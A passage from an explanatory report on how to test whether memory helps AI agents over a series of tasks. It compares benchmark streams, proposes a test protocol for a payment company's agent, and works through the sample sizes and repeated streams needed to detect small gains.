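| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| AWM | 44.5% | 39.6% |

The best and worst of the seven memory designs are 27 points apart in the compositional stream and 9 in the naive one. AWM ranks first in the naive stream and last in the compositional one. Someone who ran only the naive stream would probably have picked the wrong design for tasks that build on each other.

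Shu and colleagues conclude that naive streams have limited power to distinguish memory designs, but this may be partly because there were few problems. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/144, which would fit 48 problems attempted three times, so the 9-point spread would amount to four or five problems. The naive stream is also useful for showing when memory hurts performance. None of the seven designs beat the agent without memory there, and DC-RS lost more than nine points. Testing only on the compositional stream would have missed this risk, because DC-RS made a small gain there.

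A reference run labelled as receiving the solution to the easier problem scored 59.0%, almost eight points below MemProbe. MemProbe's agent may have learned something useful besides the solution from its earlier attempts, such as the expected output format, or it may have been lucky on about four problems.

On ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments, memory made less difference. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists MemProbe first at 66.7%, ReAct at 64.4%, and the two other memory designs below 60%. The companion page, *Agent task performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Block Stream*, covers a version of the stream arranged in blocks. There, MemProbe came last at 60.0%, and no design beat ReAct. If the test had 90 tasks, which would fit most of the percentages, MemProbe's drop between the two streams is only six tasks.

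The best first-pass score on research questions was 55% in the naive stream and 90% in the compositional one, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code*. That difference measures the value of memory only if an agent without memory would score equally well on both sets of questions.

### Control against realism

A stream with planted connections shows what an agent can do with relevant experience, but the tester decides how much of it the stream contains. *SWE-Bench-CL* gives the tester less control over this. Joshi and colleagues took 273 real issues from eight software projects and ordered them mainly by date. The code therefore changes between tasks as it did in the real project, and old notes can go out of date without the tester intervening.

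An agent may have little to learn from earlier tasks in such a stream. Only 100 of the 273 issues involve files that another issue in the sequence also changes, and the share ranges from 13% in one project to 59% in another. The correct fixes have an average cosine similarity of 0.18, and only one pair exceeds 0.4. Joshi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because an agent can't succeed by copying an old fix. But if memory makes no difference to the results, the tester can't tell whether the agent failed to learn or had nothing to learn.

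Joshi and colleagues sorted the issues by how long a person would need to fix them, quickest first, as well as by date. A falling score could therefore come from harder issues or from forgetting, so the stream needs a stateless baseline on every issue.

Their combined score adds a choice of its own. In the usual weighted form of the harmonic mean, β sets how much more stability S counts than plasticity P:

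F = (1 + β²) × P × S / (β² × P + S)

With β = 1, an agent with P = 0.70 and S = 0.90 ties with one with the values reversed. With β = 2, the first agent scores 0.85 and the second 0.73, and with β = 0.5 the scores swap. A team that uses a combined score should fix β before it sees any results.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine real tasks with a planned order. They built five streams of 100 tasks, in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work, from a pool of about 30,000. A language model labelled the skills each task requires and judged, for sampled pairs of tasks, whether practising one would help with the other. The researchers then put easier tasks first, giving priority to those likely to help with many later ones. Two people checked 400 of the model's judgements and agreed exactly with 89%.

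The planned order only slightly increased how often nearby tasks shared skills. A second model found that 25.7% of the skills a task needed had come up in the previous five tasks, compared with 20.4% in a random order. So the streams are closer to a naive stream than to AgentCL's compositional ones, where a later task builds directly on an earlier one.

Keeping state from task to task still raised the average reward in 13 of the 15 model-domain combinations, by about 7 points overall, compared with the same agent wiped before every task. For two models in three domains, Guan and colleagues also ran a version that kept the history and feedback in context but had no skill library. The averages were 46.5 for the wiped agents, 56.9 with plain context and 56.8 with a skill library, so the library explains almost none of the gain.

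The gain may not reflect better medical or legal work either. The largest jump for GPT-5.3-Codex came on healthcare questions with short, exact answers, where its accuracy rose from 32% to 86% with either kind of memory. Feedback on a few such questions may teach an agent how to word the answer. A test can check this by giving the wiped agent the format rules in advance.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) uses a highly controlled stream, with two related basic tasks before each advanced one. This kind of stream is most useful for choosing between memory designs. To decide whether to turn memory on at all, an operator needs a stream closer to the agent's actual work, including unrelated tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* and *SWE-Bench-CL* both lack such a mixture.

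### A protocol for three unrelated kinds of task

The payment company from the earlier examples could test its agent on software repairs, refunds and supplier searches. It would write templates that generate new tasks of each kind, such as refund requests with different customers, products and dates. Each stream would have 120 tasks. The first 90 would contain 30 of each kind, and the last 30 would contain ten new ones of each kind in shuffled order.

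Chen and colleagues describe a stream by the mixture from which each task comes. At position t, that mixture is:

P(t) = w₁(t) D₁ + w₂(t) D₂ + w₃(t) D₃

Here D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the pools of repairs, refunds and searches, and the weights w add up to 1. The company runs the first 90 tasks in three arrangements. In the isolated arrangement, three separate agents each see one kind of task, so each agent has one weight that is always 1. In the blocked arrangement, the weights are (1, 0, 0) for 30 tasks, then (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1). In the mixed arrangement, each weight is about a third throughout.

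Before the last 30 tasks, the company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. The change has to come this late because in some block orders the agent gets no refund tasks until task 61, and it needs to learn the 30-day window before that belief can become outdated.

The testers also save copies of the stored state and test them with learning switched off. After each block, the copy attempts 20 new tasks of the kind the agent has just learned. In the mixed arrangement, the copy attempts all 60 after task 90. At the end of the stream, a new copy attempts the same 60 test tasks. The agent can't remember these tasks because earlier test attempts are never added to its store. Reusing them ensures that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for forgetting.

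| Part of the test | Failure that could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Wiped agent, run as often as the agent with memory | Memory that lowers the score while the harness's tools raise it |
| Bare model with only the tools it needs | A harness that does badly when empty, so that any memory looks like a gain |
| Isolated arrangement | Memory that does harm even on one kind of task, which the tester would blame on mixing |
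| Blocked arrangement | Loss of a skill during a long stretch of other work |
| Mixed arrangement | Advice from one kind of task misapplied to the next |
| Several orders | Harm that occurs only when one kind follows another |
| Fresh instances that return | Memorised answers that pass for a skill |
| Change of facts | Confident use of a rule that no longer holds |
| Final test with learning frozen | Forgetting that the agent hides by quickly relearning |
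| Cost of every step | A gain that costs more than it is worth |

Blocks of three kinds of task can be arranged in six orders. Three orders are enough to put each kind in each position once: repairs–refunds–searches, refunds–searches–repairs, and searches–repairs–refunds. But none of these orders puts refunds directly after searches, so the company should use all six if it can.

The testers have to decide in advance which tasks count as one kind. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) describes tests that divide experience by category, by goal or by time period. If the company counts card refunds and bank-transfer refunds as one kind, a gain on the first can hide a loss on the second.

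For the change of facts, half of the refund tests should depend on the length of the window, and the other half, such as refunds for a wrong item, should not. If the agent gets worse only on the tests that depend on the window, it is probably using the old rule. If it gets worse on both kinds, it has more likely forgotten something general about refunds.

An agent that always follows its newest note would pass this part, so the stream should also include a temporary exception, such as the holiday promotion. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) checks for such shortcuts by running simple rules, including "prefer the most recent value", alongside the real memory systems. Its test protocol is also called MemProbe but is unrelated to the memory design in AgentCL. The protocol includes a run that gives the agent the right evidence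 directly. If an agent fails normally but succeeds with that evidence, the problem is retrieval.

The blocked arrangement puts particular pressure on retrieval, where old and new experiences compete (Hu, Long and Wang, *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, 2026). The frozen copies let the company investigate this without repeating the stream. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) used a 12-round stream of code repairs in which the same kinds of task recurred. With the learned skills held fixed, a skill that helped its own kind of task could raise or lower overall performance, depending only on which tasks could retrieve it. The company could rerun the final refund test with only refund notes available. If the score recovers, notes from the other jobs were interfering.

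The score during the stream matters as well as the final one. Chen and colleagues note that a damaged skill lowers performance at every later position in the stream until the agent relearns it. An agent that repairs software badly for 50 tasks and then recovers can still pass the final test.

Final scores can also miss an early benefit. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, agents that kept their state led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through their time budget, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Recording time and money spent throughout the run would show that gain. The spending recorded should include the cost of writing and maintaining memory. *Grounding Agent Memory* reports gain per dollar but leaves out the cost of writing and checking the notes.

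### How many tasks it takes to detect a small gain

Suppose the company runs each task once with stored state and once without, and the two results differ on 20% of tasks. The agent succeeds only with memory on 11% and only without it on 9%, which is a gain of 2 points. If the n pairs are independent, the standard error of the gain is:

√((0.20 − 0.02²) / n)

With 900 pairs, this is about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 3 points in each direction, so a measured gain of 2 points could easily be chance. A test of this size would detect a true 2-point gain only about 27% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs:

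n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 pairs

For comparison, each combination of model, method and arrangement in the AgentStream experiment had 900 attempts, and the average gain in every arrangement was under 1.5 points. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer tasks. If the results still differ on 20% of tasks, about 150 pairs are enough to detect a 10-point loss.

### Why whole streams must be repeated

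These figures assume that each pair of results adds new information, but tasks in one stream share a store. If the agent writes "retry any refund that seems to fail" on task 8, the rule can affect every refund among the 112 tasks that follow, and all the resulting failures come from that one event.

An extreme example is GPT-5.4 with A-Mem on AgentStream's customer service tasks, where the standard deviation across the three task orders is 36 points. If the 50 tasks were independent and the agent solved half of them on average, the standard deviation between runs would be about 7 points.

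A standard correction estimates how many independent pairs a set of streams is worth. For k streams of m tasks each:

effective pairs = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the gains on two tasks from the same stream. With an invented ρ of only 0.02, three streams of 300 tasks provide as much information as about 129 independent pairs, and the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 3.9. Longer streams hardly help, because no stream can provide more information than 1/ρ = 50 independent pairs. To detect a 2-point gain, the company would need about 110 streams of 120 tasks.

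Each repeat must start with an empty store and, ideally, use new tasks and a different order. The tester then calculates one average gain per stream and treats the streams as the sample. If six streams gave gains of 5, 1, −2, 4, 3 and 1 points, the average would be 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The company couldn't conclude that memory helped, even though five of the six streams improved.

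Even with a large final test, the learning run needs to be repeated. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) uses 250 examples of each task for learning, 50 for deciding which changes to accept and 500 for testing. Keeping these sets separate is good practice, since an agent may look better on the examples that shaped it. With 500 test examples and the same 20% disagreement, the standard error is about 2 points. But that error applies only to the stored state from one learning run, and another run might store something quite different.

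### What a smaller budget can leave out

This test is probably too expensive for most teams. Running 110 streams with and without memory takes 26,400 attempts. At AgentStream's baseline costs per task, that is about $7,900 with GPT-5.4 and $107,000 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, before the extra cost of memory. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* made most of its comparisons only once, citing cost. It repeated them three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gain in research efficiency varied by up to 7.14 points. The paper calls this small relative to the overall effects, which is fair for the two agents that gained about 21 points, but it is larger than the average gains of GPT-5.6 Sol itself (6.1 points) and GPT-5.4 (3.0 points).

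The best way to save money is to decide how large an effect matters. The company may not care about 2 points on supplier searches, but it would care about a 10-point loss on refunds. With the same assumptions, about five streams would be enough to detect a 10-point loss across all tasks, and about seven would be enough to detect one on refunds alone, which make up 40 of each stream's 120 tasks. Adding a few more would be sensible, because so few streams give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary.

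The full protocol takes 7,200 attempts across six streams. Each of the three arrangements and two baselines needs 240 attempts per stream, half of them in the tests with learning frozen. It is worth the money to have the wiped agent take those tests twice, because any apparent forgetting it shows is noise.

Several parts can shrink without much loss:

- The wiped agent and the bare model are unaffected by order, so one set of baseline runs can serve every arrangement. The bare model's runs can also serve every memory design, as can the wiped agent's if the designs share a harness.
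- The bare model can attempt a sample of the tasks, since its main purpose is to expose a harness that does badly when empty.
- The company can start with the mixed arrangement, if that is closest to its real work, and add the isolated and blocked ones only if one kind of task gets worse. It would then risk missing a skill that fades during a long block of other work.
- Three block orders can replace six if the company accepts that some pairs of neighbouring blocks never occur.

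Switching to a cheaper model is riskier, because its results can't be used to predict how memory will affect the model the company will deploy. In AgentStream, the same methods helped Gemini and hurt GPT-5.4. A cheaper model is still useful for finding faults in the test software.

One long stream gives a less precise estimate of the gain than several shorter streams with the same total number of tasks. With ρ at 0.02, 720 tasks are worth about 213 independent pairs when split into six streams of 120, but only 47 in a single stream. A long stream is still necessary to find failures that appear only after hundreds of tasks, such as a notes file that outgrows the space in the prompt. The company could run one or two long streams and read the logs for these failures, while using the shorter streams to estimate the gain.
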